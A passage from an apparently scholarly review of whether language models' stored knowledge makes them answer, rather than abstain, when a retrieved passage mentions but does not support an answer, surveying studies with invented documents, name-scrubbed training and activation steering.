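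The prompt let the model reply that a question was unanswerable if the passage was unhelpful and the model did not know the answer. When the passage was unhelpful, Llama-3 70B still abstained on 43.3% of the questions whose answers it knew. According to Kim and colleagues, models base abstention mostly on the passage and largely overlook their knowledge.

The model abstained too often on questions it knew (43.3%), but knowing the answer may still have had a large effect. If the model had abstained on 90% of the unknown questions, for example, knowing the answer would have cut abstention by about half. The prompt may also have encouraged abstention. It included two worked examples, and the one that ended in abstention paired an unhelpful passage with a question the model did not know. The model sees only the passage and the reply, so it could easily have inferred that it should abstain whenever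 a passage is unhelpful.

*UniKnow*, the later version of the paper, still reports that wrong abstentions were most common when the model knew the answer and the passage was unhelpful, and rare when the passage was helpful. Its discussion of these errors does not repeat the claim that models largely overlook their knowledge.

The results also allow a rough check of that claim. For unhelpful passages, *UniKnow* gives the share of unknown questions on which each model abstained and the share of known questions it answered correctly. A model cannot have abstained on a question it answered correctly, so its abstention rate on known questions is at most the share it did not answer correctly.

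| Model, prompted to abstain if it does not know | Abstention on unknown questions | Abstention on known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 37% | at most 34% |
| Llama-2 13B | 40% | at most 29% |
| Llama-3 8B | 46% | at most 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | at most 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49% | at most 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | at most 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | at most 74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73% | at most 70% |

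Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B each abstained at least 19 points less often on questions they knew, so knowing the answer did affect whether they abstained. The passage probably still mattered more, since these models seldom abstained when it was helpful. For most of the Qwen models, the limits are too loose to show whether knowing the answer made a difference. Qwen2.5-7B answered 54% of known questions correctly when the prompt did not mention abstaining and 26% when it did, so abstentions probably replaced many of the correct answers. *UniKnow* tested no model larger than 14B, so it does not check the earlier result for Llama-3 70B.

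Training again strengthened the link between knowledge and abstention. Llama-3 8B, trained on 4,000 question-passage pairs covering all four scenarios, abstained on 75% of unknown questions and at most 33% of known ones. In the first version of the study, a similarly trained model did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question and again abstained on more of those it knew.

### Passages chosen by their effect

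The way researchers select unhelpful passages can determine the result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, built a similar test with known and unknown questions and relevant and irrelevant passages. To make sure an irrelevant passage gave no help, they kept it only if the model never answered correctly in several attempts while reading it.

For a question the model knows, this rule excludes every passage that left the model able to answer from memory. The researchers then tested four models with a prompt that did not offer abstention as an option. On the questions people had typed into Google, each model was right almost exactly 50% of the time, as expected if it always succeeded with relevant passages and never with irrelevant ones. The models knew half of the answers, but their failure to use that knowledge follows from how the researchers chose the passages,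 so it is not evidence about how models treat irrelevant text in general.

The rule is even less suitable for testing interference. If a passage mentioned Mary Shelley without saying that she wrote *Frankenstein*, and the model named her anyway, the rule would count the passage as too helpful and remove it. The test would lose exactly the cases in which a mention led the model to answer from memory.

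### Facts that models cannot have learned

Models sometimes fail closed-book tests on facts they have stored, so a failed test does not prove that a model lacks the fact. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) reduced this problem by asking about additions to the video game Minecraft that the game's wiki documented only after 31 March 2025. The search software could retrieve only older pages. They checked the models' published knowledge cut-offs and asked the questions without retrieval to look for leaks.

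One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer of eight. With passages from the older pages, it abstained. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and so provided no points. Thakur and colleagues call this a *premise denial* and do not count it as abstention, because the model cannot know what the developers have added since its training.

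They tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 40 configurations. Supplying five retrieved passages significantly raised correct abstention on the 300 unanswerable questions in 38 of the 40. Unhelpful passages therefore also tend to make current models abstain more. Abstaining was correct on these questions, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3 70B responded in much the same way on questions they could have answered.

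More searching undid some of the benefit. When a model could request up to two further rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on a separate set of 700 answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Supplying ten passages instead of five also reduced abstention. These results fit the earlier evidence that partly relevant text makes models more willing to answer. Knowledge of the missing fact is unlikely to explain the drop in abstention, because the models had no opportunity to learn it.

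Knowing a lot about a subject could still make a model less likely to abstain, even when it does not know the answer. When Thakur and colleagues turned reasoning on without retrieval, 8 of the 13 models abstained significantly less often, and most often denied the question's premise instead. A model that denies the existence of copper horse armor may be relying on a remembered list of the kinds that did exist.

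The Minecraft questions cannot show what happens when the model knows the answer. The 700 answerable questions do not help, because the search software returned the passage containing the required fact for 91% of them. The models were also free to use their memory. When Thakur and colleagues prompted models to answer only from the retrieved text, the models declined many of the answerable questions. A test of interference needs such an instruction, so its abstention rates could differ considerably from those in any of these studies.

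### A removed paper that the model remembers

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) compared models that remembered a text with models that did not, and varied whether the models were given the text. The study measured hedging rather than abstention. Zyskind asked six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied a given research question. An answer counted as *hedged* if it did not plainly state either that the question had been studied or that it was open. Typical hedged answers described the question as partly studied, or as open but with most of the work already done in earlier papers.

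Zyskind created open questions by taking questions that published papers had answered and changing one or two core parts, such as the method or the outcome. The original paper was then closely related to the new question but did not answer it. Each model received this paper with three others. In a second condition, Zyskind replaced the original paper with one that shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. In separate yes-or-no checks, the models judged the questions unstudied in 97% of cases with the original paper and 91% without it. Most of the hedging therefore did not come from a failure to recognize that the question was open.

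Zyskind tested each model's memory by asking it, with no papers supplied, which work answered the original question. Replacing that paper reduced hedging by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember it and by 14 points when it did, a difference of 33 points (95% confidence interval 16 to 50). When models received only papers on the same topic, answers that named the missing paper anyway were hedged 81% of the time, compared with 17% of other answers.

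Hedging resembles a failure to abstain in that the model treats a related paper as though it covered most of the question, much as a model might treat a mention of Mary Shelley as evidence that she wrote the novel. But the correct reply here is a definite statement that the question is open, whereas a model that abstains gives no answer. Zyskind also did not tell the models to use only the supplied papers, so they were free to bring up a paper they remembered. Their mistake was to overstate how much of the question it had covered.

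If hedging is a valid proxy for failing to abstain, the result is evidence against interference. Supplying the paper increased hedging by 47 points when the model did not remember it and by 14 when it did, whereas interference would produce the larger increase when the model remembered it. The increase was probably smaller for remembered papers because the model already had much of the information in the supplied text. This explanation may not apply to a passage that only mentions an answer. The sentence about Mary Shelley in Geneva contains no information about who wrote *Frankenstein*, so memory cannot make its contents redundant in the same way.

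Memory may not explain the whole difference between 14 and 47 points either. Anthropic's systems remembered most of the removed papers and were also less affected by the removal, so other differences between the two companies' systems could contribute. The comparison of 81% with 17% has a similar weakness, because a model that already thinks a question is largely answered has a reason to name the paper it believes answered it. In a wider test of 22 models, the more capable ones remembered more papers and more often failed to say plainly that a question was open when they judged it open. Capability was still linked to this failure after Zyskind accounted for how many papers each model recalled.

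### Two of the four cells are empty

The results closest to the four-cell test are for Llama-3 8B in *UniKnow* and Qwen2.5-7B in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The table gives both models' abstention rates with unhelpful passages.

| | Answer not mentioned (Llama-3 8B) | Mentions not recorded (Qwen2.5-7B) | Answer mentioned but not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unknown questions** | 46% | 37% | no result |
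| **Known questions** | at most 27% | 35.5% | no result |

Thakur and colleagues add results for current models on questions the models do not know, mostly with passages that do not mention the answer. None of these studies reports abstention separately for passages that mention the answer without supporting it, for either known or unknown questions.

Researchers could find passages that mention an answer without supporting it among the search results that *UniKnow* skipped. For each question, *UniKnow* passed over any result that contained the answer and used the best one that did not. Some of the skipped passages must state the answer, but others probably only mention it, and human annotators could pick those out.

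For Llama-3 8B, knowing the answer lowered abstention by at least 19 percentage points when the passage did not mention it. The corresponding figure for passages that do mention the answer is missing, but it would have to be larger to show interference. That may be impossible if a mention has a strong effect by itself. Suppose a mention reduced abstention on unknown questions from 46% to 15%. Knowledge could then lower the rate by at most 15 points, so the measured interference would be negative even if the model never abstained on a question it knew.

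## What happens when the model's knowledge is taken away

Questions that a model can answer closed-book differ from those it cannot in fame, difficulty and other ways, so a difference in abstention between them may not come from knowledge. Two experiments from 2026 keep the questions the same and remove the knowledge. One replaces the real names, dates and numbers in a document with invented ones, so the model's memorised facts no longer apply. The other trains a model on text without names, so that it memorises few facts. McKenna and colleagues' placeholder test made the first change on a smaller scale, in pairs of sentences.

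### Documents with everything real replaced

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of documents, one about real people and places and one with invented names in their place. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, became Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Models did better with the real names, even when they could retrieve the documents they needed. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to single documents and added questions that the document does not answer.

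The dataset uses 100 texts on famous subjects, mostly the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions for each text. Three require finding a stated fact, three require arithmetic, three involve dates, and three require other inferences. In each group of three, one question has an answer that changes when the names and numbers in the text change, one has an answer that stays the same, and one has no answer in the text. A model should therefore abstain on 400 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, and 15 people checked them and had to intervene in almost half.

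Tighidet and colleagues then made ten invented variants of every document, using written rules to keep each one coherent. For example, if the original has 9 injured and 5 dead for a total of 14 casualties, the variant's numbers must also add up. One variant describes a country called Velanthor, which was liberated in 1938 and has had its current system of government since 1949. The original is evidently about France, where those years were 1944 and 1958.

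The prompt required the models to use only the document and to reply "Cannot be determined" if it did not establish the answer, so answering from memory was an error.

### Abstention barely changed

If knowledge makes models answer when they should abstain, they should abstain more often on the invented documents than on the real ones. The table shows the change in correct abstention, in percentage points, when invented documents replaced real ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The reasoning column combines arithmetic, dates and other inferences.

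| Model | Reasoning questions | Stated-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B Instruct | +4.2 (+0.8 to +7.6) | +1.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +2.3 (+0.1 to +4.7) | +2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.8 (−2.7 to +4.3) | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.4 (−4.2 to +3.5) | +2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −1.0 (−3.8 to +1.8) | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.9 (−4.5 to +0.6) | −1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.7 (−5.4 to +0.1) | −1.4 |
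| OLMo-3-7B Think | −5.5 (−9.1 to −1.9) | −2.4 |

Tighidet and colleagues see a hint, though not a statistically significant one, that familiar content makes models answer without evidence. They suggest that a model answers from memory when a real document lacks the answer, but cannot do so when the document is invented. The table offers little support for this explanation. On reasoning questions, five of the nine models abstained less with invented documents. The average change across models was −0.3 points on reasoning questions and +0.5 on stated-fact questions, or about −0.1 for all 400 together. The two versions of OLMo changed in opposite directions, and both intervals exclude zero.

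GPT-OSS-120B and Claude even got clearly worse on unanswerable arithmetic questions when everything in the document was invented, correctly abstaining 5.6 and 5.3 points less often, respectively. With 36 combinations of model and question type, one or two such results could occur by chance.

The models also had little room to improve, because they already abstained on most unanswerable questions when given real documents. The accuracy figures for the other kinds of question imply that OLMo Instruct did so about 86% of the time, OLMo Think 88% and Qwen3.5-35B 95%. Claude's rate must have been at least 89%.

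Two opposite effects may also have cancelled out. Having nothing to remember may have led models to abstain correctly more often, but the invented documents were also harder to read correctly. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, accuracy fell in every model, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. A model that follows a document less well may also fail to notice that something is missing from it, and so abstain correctly less often.

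### Do the documents mention the missing answers?

Interference requires a passage that mentions the answer, and Tighidet and colleagues do not say how many of their unanswerable questions have one. Their annotators checked that the document did not support an answer, but such a document can still mention it. Some probably do, since the documents are full of names and numbers. For example, a text on the Apollo programme could name Neil Armstrong as an astronaut without saying who first walked on the Moon.

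They also did not run a closed-book test. They assumed that models know the documents' subjects because the subjects are famous, but an unanswerable question may be about a detail that no model remembers. In that case, replacing the names removes no relevant knowledge and should not change how often the models abstain.

Researchers could close both gaps with the existing documents. When a real document mentions the real answer, each invented variant mentions the invented counterpart in the same place, so switching to a variant removes the model's knowledge of the answer but keeps the mention. They could take the questions that a model answers correctly closed-book, sort them by whether the real document mentions the answer, and measure the effect of knowledge separately in each group. This would fill all four cells of the table for interference. The groups would still contain different questions,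 but each question would serve as its own control for the loss of knowledge.

### Wrong answers were rarely the real ones

Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether a model's wrong answers about invented documents were real facts it had remembered. They asked, for example, how many years passed between Velanthor's liberation and the start of its current system of government. OLMo Instruct answered 9. The correct answer for Velanthor is 11 and the real answer for France is 14, so the model was wrong but had not repeated the French answer. By their measure, the real answer accounted for only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions, depending on the model.

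This rules out the simplest explanation of the fall in accuracy, that models skip the document and repeat a stored answer. The percentages do understate how often models did this, because they are averages over all questions and count a question that a model never failed as zero. Tighidet and colleagues say this only about a follow-up test, but the main figures make sense only if they were calculated the same way. Claude's rate on stated-fact questions was 1.0% with 41 failures, and 1.0% of 41 is less than half an answer. Even if every stored answer came from a question that the model failed in all ten variants, stored answers could make up at most 19% of any model's failures on reasoning questions.

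An invented name is also unlikely to make a model recall the real answer. The follow-up test therefore kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still between 2.0% and 3.2% in the four models tested.

Neither test measures abstention, because both used only questions that the document answers. Tighidet and colleagues do not report whether models that wrongly answered unanswerable questions about real documents gave the true fact, which would help show whether the models were using what they already knew.

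The fall in accuracy may not be due to memorised facts. If it were, the replacement should have lowered accuracy most on documents whose names occur most often in the training text. The researchers could count these occurrences for OLMo Think, and they found no clear relationship between name frequency and the fall in accuracy (correlation of −0.10, with an interval that includes zero).

Invented names can still be familiar to a model. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna reported recognising a specific person behind 14% to 20% of made-up names. The structure left after the names are replaced can also reveal the original, as Velanthor's history reveals France.

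### Failing to abstain with nothing to remember

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on invented news, so if they still answered unsupported questions, remembered facts could not be the cause. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional storylines, news articles about them, and multiple-choice questions that always included an "unanswerable" option.

Many questions required two facts from different articles. For example, one question asked what the writer of an investigative piece had questioned about a certification programme. Answering it required knowing that Selvia Renek wrote the piece and that Renek questioned whether the programme was robust enough. Without the first fact, the articles still mention the answer but don't support it, because they no longer connect Renek to the piece. No model can know the answer from training.

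When one or both facts were missing, Qwen2.5-14B, the best of seven open models, chose "unanswerable" for 44.9% of these questions. The worst, a small Phi-3, did so for 3.1%. The models abstained most often when both facts were missing and least often when the answer was present but the connecting fact was missing. In that last case, 70% to 91% of their errors were the original answer.

These models are old, and the multiple-choice format helped them guess. Given no articles and four options without "unanswerable", GPT-4 Turbo answered 53.6% of the two-fact questions correctly, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Glockner and colleagues suspect this is because text written by a language model follows patterns that another model can predict. But the abstention result matches what Pagadala and colleagues found with partial evidence, and it means that a mention can lower abstention considerably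 even when the model doesn't already know the answer.

### Training on text without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, changed the model instead of the document. They trained small models in pairs. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, settings and amount of training text, but for one of them, software first replaced the names in the text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name usually kept its placeholder throughout a document and received a new one in the next, so the model could learn that authors write novels, but not that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. Numbers and dates stayed in the text, and the software missed an estimated 10% to 13% of names.

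Closed-book accuracy fell sharply. In a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens, the standard model scored 27.3% on LAMA, a set of simple facts, while the knowledgeless model scored 2.1%. On SQuAD questions, they scored 24.7% and 1.1%.

Part of this collapse could be an artefact of the test. Cohen and colleagues normally replace names with placeholders in the test questions too, and no model could answer from memory where PERSON184 was born. They report the same closed-book average for a knowledgeless model, 2.9%, with placeholders and with real names in the test questions, which suggests that the training removed the knowledge. However, it is surprising that such different conditions produced identical figures, and they do not discuss it.

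They then gave each model the five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked highest for each question, and allowed it to abstain. The table shows how often each model abstained for three amounts of training text, with the standard model's figure first and the knowledgeless model's second. FEVER is a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

| Question set | 2.5 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
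|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 11% → 18% | 13% → 20% | 14% → 22% |
| Natural Questions | 9% → 17% | 11% → 19% | 12% → 21% |
| TriviaQA | 8% → 15% | 10% → 17% | 11% → 19% |

The knowledgeless model abstained seven to nine percentage points more often than the standard model in every comparison. It also scored higher (44.9 versus 35.7 on Natural Questions at 10 billion tokens), so it was not merely more reluctant to answer. But it still answered about four questions in five despite having almost no stored facts, and many of its answers were wrong.

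### Were the extra abstentions justified?

Cohen and colleagues write that the knowledgeless models abstain more when evidence is insufficient. Their figures do not establish this, because each abstention rate covers all the questions in a set, whether or not the retrieved passages contained the answer. The extra abstentions could have been on questions with sufficient evidence.

The paper splits the models' scores by whether the search found the passage that annotators had marked as the right one. Without that passage, the standard model scored 54.3 and the knowledgeless model 62.7. Since the knowledgeless model cannot recall facts, some of the other passages must have supported the answer, or the model must have guessed well. Splitting the abstention rates in the same way would therefore not have isolated insufficient passages either.

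Another test used passages that had been cut short or had misleading sentences inserted. The knowledgeless model abstained 23% of the time and the standard model 14%. The paper gives only one rate per model, not separate rates for shortened and misleading passages.

A test with a search tool is more relevant to the question. The models could search, answer directly or abstain, and after a search they had to answer from the results or abstain. On Natural Questions, the rate of unsupported answers was 21.5% for the standard model and 13.2% for the knowledgeless one. The knowledgeless model also searched more often, 56% of the time compared with 41%. A model that answers without searching has no evidence to rely on, so much of the improvement may come from searching more often rather than from judging better what the results support.

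One example does seem to show this effect. The claim was that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, and the evidence neither supported nor refuted it. The standard model judged the claim false, while the knowledgeless model replied that there was not enough information. In another example, however, it was the standard model that wrongly abstained. The evidence stated that Leonardo DiCaprio played Jack in *Titanic* and was born in Los Angeles, but despite the familiar names, the model replied that there was not enough information to say where the actor who played Jack was born.

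### Placeholders remove more than facts

The two models in a pair also received different text at test time. The standard model received "Taylor Swift" and the knowledgeless model received a placeholder, so either the missing knowledge or the missing name could have made the knowledgeless model abstain more often.

Replacing names with placeholders can remove information that a reader needs. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about solar eclipses in which software had replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location placeholders. More than one option then seemed plausible, and the model chose a wrong one when abstaining would have been reasonable.

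Placeholders can also break the link between a question and its evidence, because the software used by Cohen and colleagues treats "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as different people. If the question uses one form and the passage the other, the passage no longer supports the answer, and a model is right to abstain. This cannot have happened too often, or the knowledgeless models would not have scored higher, but it could account for some of the seven to nine points.

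Cohen and colleagues also tested a knowledgeless model on text with its real names. Its score on FEVER fell from 93.8 to 89.6, and its scores on four other tasks changed by less than two points. They do not report how often the model abstained in this test, so it is unclear whether the higher abstention rate persists when the text has real names. They also did not test a standard model on text with placeholders. Abstention rates for both conditions would separate the effect of training from the effect of the wording.

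Another comparison by Cohen and colleagues suggests that the placeholders themselves matter. They trained a model on text after swapping each name for a random name of the same type. This should also destroy most facts, since the name Mary Shelley, for example, would appear in statements about other people. On Natural Questions, this model scored 38.1, the standard model 35.7, and the knowledgeless model 44.9. If random names removed as much knowledge as placeholders did, lack of knowledge explains only about a quarter of the knowledgeless model's improvement over the standard model. Cohen and colleagues do not report the random-name model's abstention rate. They also do not report its closed-book accuracy, so it may have kept more facts than intended.

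Fine-tuning may also have affected the two models in each pair differently. The models were too small and had been trained on too little text to follow instructions well, so Cohen and colleagues trained them further on examples from each question set. A standard model can answer some of those examples from memory even when the passage doesn't help, and training rewards it for doing so, whereas a knowledgeless model can learn only from the passage. Longpre and colleagues had found that training with less relevant passages made models rely more on memory. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the standard model to abstain less, even on questions whose answers it did not know.

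The way the researchers set the threshold for abstaining may also explain some of the difference. In their calibration tests, they chose a separate confidence threshold for each model to best balance answering often with answering correctly. If they did the same in the retrieval tests, the abstention rates partly reflect those thresholds.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, while current models train on trillions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may differ at that scale. They also trained models with half or three quarters of the detected names replaced, and closed-book accuracy fell in steps from 34.1% to 20.9%, 9.0% and 2.9%. They report abstention only for the two extremes, so it is unclear whether abstention rose in matching steps, which would strengthen the case for knowledge as the cause.

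### Why the two experiments differ

Losing familiar content had almost no overall effect on abstention in *MemoReason*, while Cohen and colleagues' knowledgeless models abstained more in every test. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. Tighidet and colleagues counted correct abstentions on questions the document could not answer, and the models whose rates can be calculated already abstained on most of those. Cohen and colleagues counted all abstentions, correct or not. Their standard models abstained on 8% to 14% of questions and their knowledgeless models on 15% to 22%.

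The two changes also had opposite effects on how well the models used a text. Modern models trained on real names read invented documents less accurately, which could hide a benefit from not knowing the answer. The knowledgeless models read text in the form they were trained on and used it better than the standard models did. A model that reads more accurately is more likely to detect that a passage lacks the answer, even if memory did not contribute to the other model's errors. Knowledge could therefore lower abstention slightly in both experiments, or in neither.

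*MemoReason* is the better test of cause for a particular model because it keeps the model, the instruction and the structure of the question the same, so any average difference must come from the content. But that content includes numbers and dates as well as names, and their relative effects differ between models. On questions whose answers stayed the same, replacing only the names lowered OLMo Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while replacing only the numbers and dates lowered it by 0.6. For Qwen3.5-35B, the drops were 1.7 and 4.5 points, respectively.

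Cohen and colleagues change what the model has learned, which replacing words in a document cannot do, but they also change how it learned to read. Their model trained on random names comes closest to separating these two effects. It could read "Mary Shelley travelled to Geneva in 1816" with no stored link between her name and *Frankenstein*. Comparing whether it and a standard model abstain when given the same sentence and question would test the effect of the missing fact without removing the name.

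## What inside the model could produce the effect

Three mechanisms could lead a model to name Mary Shelley after reading the sentence about Geneva. The model may be confident that she wrote *Frankenstein*. Her name may be familiar, and familiarity may switch off a tendency to decline. Or memory and the passage may each make her name a more likely output. These explanations predict different results in the four cells, although more than one could be true of the same model.

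Much of the evidence comes from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Researchers average the activations over prompts of one kind, subtract the average for another kind, and call the difference a *direction*. They can then *steer* the model by adding the direction to its activations. If this changes the replies, the activations affect behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

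### Confidence in the answer

The confidence account holds that a model finds its most likely answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and abstains if the estimate is below a threshold. The passage matters only if it changes the estimate. A model that is sure the answer is Mary Shelley would rarely abstain, whether or not the passage mentions her. A model that does not know the author would usually abstain, though a name in the passage might raise its estimate enough for it to answer. A mention would then lower abstention mainly on unknown questions, and interference would be zero or negative. The exception is when the model partly remembers the answer, because a mention could then raise its estimate above the threshold.

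Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match how often it was right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or any other predictor they tested. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

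Confidence was still a rough guide. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to answer and 30.0% when it could abstain, so the option to abstain reduced its correct answers by more than half.

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence causally affects abstention. They computed a direction from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. Adding the direction lowered the rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

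This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and in the fifth option, so part of the direction may be a tendency to pick the fifth option. They also estimate that 67% of the effect occurred through a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is almost the same as the outcome.

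If knowledge lowers abstention by raising confidence, models should abstain less on questions they can answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives abstention rates for factual questions that models had first answered without an option to abstain.

| Model | Abstention after a correct first answer | Abstention after a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
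| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.1% | 16.9% |

All four models abstained less after a correct answer, but the gap ranged from under 3 points to 20. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, which would narrow the gap.

The account also requires that a model's confidence in its answer depend little on whether the question should be answered at all. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters by training simple classifiers to tell ordinary factual questions from questions with no definite answer, such as philosophical ones. Each classifier's score is how often it ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, so guessing scores 50%. Classifiers that used the model's confidence scored 54% to 67%, while those that used its activations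 scored 97% to 99%.

A classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 87%, which makes the second result less impressive. Wagner therefore repeated the test on questions from an internet forum, some of which rested on a false assumption. Scores were 50% to 58% using the models' confidence, 59% using the words alone, and 69% to 73% using the activations. The activations carried some information about which questions were faulty, but the models' confidence carried almost none.

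Telling a model to look for faults did not make it much better at finding them. When told to point out false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of the faulty questions but also 57% of the sound ones. The stricter instruction that Rayeed and colleagues tried with their drug pages was similarly indiscriminate.

These questions came without passages, and the confidence account fits results with passages less well. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, unhelpful passages made Qwen2.5-7B refuse many questions it could otherwise answer. Confidence alone can explain this only if the passages greatly lowered the model's confidence in answers it could recall.

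### A signal that the passage falls short

Abstention could instead depend on a separate signal that the passage doesn't support an answer. Lavi, Milo and Geva (*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, 2025) looked for such a signal in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They gave the models questions with passages, half of which lacked the information needed to answer, and a prompt that encouraged abstaining in those cases. They computed a direction from the difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable questions.

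Adding the direction made the models abstain on about 97% of the unanswerable questions and 95% of the answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction does not seem to depend on what a model remembers. One of the four question sets used documents that were written for that set and were not on the web. The direction from that set also identified unanswerable questions about Wikipedia text, once the researchers adjusted the threshold for classifying a question as unanswerable.

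Their error analysis comes closest to the Frankenstein case. They inspected 50 questions that were labeled "answerable" but that the direction classified as unanswerable. In 12 of them, the answer appeared in the passage but not clearly in the context of the question. By the support standard, the direction may have classified these 12 correctly despite their labels. A model's activations can therefore reflect missing support even when the passage mentions the answer.

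Twelve selected cases do not show how often this happens, and Lavi and colleagues did not run a closed-book test. Based on these cases, though, an explanation of interference has to include knowledge of the answer either weakening the signal that support is missing or outweighing it.

### Familiar names and the default of declining

According to the known-entity account, a model declines to answer by default, but recognising a familiar name suppresses that default, and the model then gives whatever answer it can produce. The suppression depends on the name being familiar, so it can happen even when the model doesn't know the answer to the question.

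Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions of this kind in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. One component was active on names the model knew, such as "12 Angry Men", and another on names it didn't know, such as "20 Angry Men".

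The researchers next asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name component made it refuse almost every time, and removing that component from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Steering with the known-name component lowered refusals only slightly. This is a problem for the account, because a mention of Mary Shelley would act through the known-name component. The steering was also very strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activations.

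*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how such components might be connected in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" components seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked something, and components for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, components for known names and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" components, and the model answered "Basketball".

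Activating the known-name and known-answer components in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting the known-answer components in the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name components did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues had to use interventions much stronger than the components' normal activity, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

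The model could be familiar with a name without knowing the answer to a question about that person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said that it could not name one with confidence. Several of the known-name and known-answer components were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

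The prediction for the four cells depends on which names appear. "Frankenstein" is a familiar name, so the question alone may switch off the default of abstaining. Abstention would then be low in both cells where the model knows the answer, and mentioning Mary Shelley in the passage would change little. Abstention would be high in both cells with an obscure novel and an obscure author, because their names would leave the default in place. Interference would appear only if one familiar name is too weak to suppress the default but two are enough. In that case, mentioning Lord Byron should reduce abstention about as much as mentioning Mary Shelley.

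These studies concern models that decline because they lack knowledge. Declining because a passage contains no answer is different, but the two may be connected. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed directions for three reasons to abstain in Qwen3-4B. They used pairs of questions that differed in only one element, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. Other pairs contrasted clear with ambiguous questions and harmless with harmful requests.

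Each direction changed how often the model abstained, both for that direction's own reason and for the other two. Itai and colleagues conclude that the three directions share a component. They didn't test passages, but Lavi, Milo and Geva did, and the direction they found also helped identify questions that no passage could settle. Missing support may therefore involve the same component. If so, a familiar name could partly cancel a correct signal that the passage lacks the answer. But the shared component might only be the last step before any refusal, with the processes leading to it otherwise separate.

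### Recall from memory and copying from the passage

In the recall-plus-copying account, one process recalls "Mary Shelley" from memory and another copies it from the passage. Each makes the name more likely relative to a reply such as "The passage does not say". This account doesn't require a confidence threshold or a default of declining.

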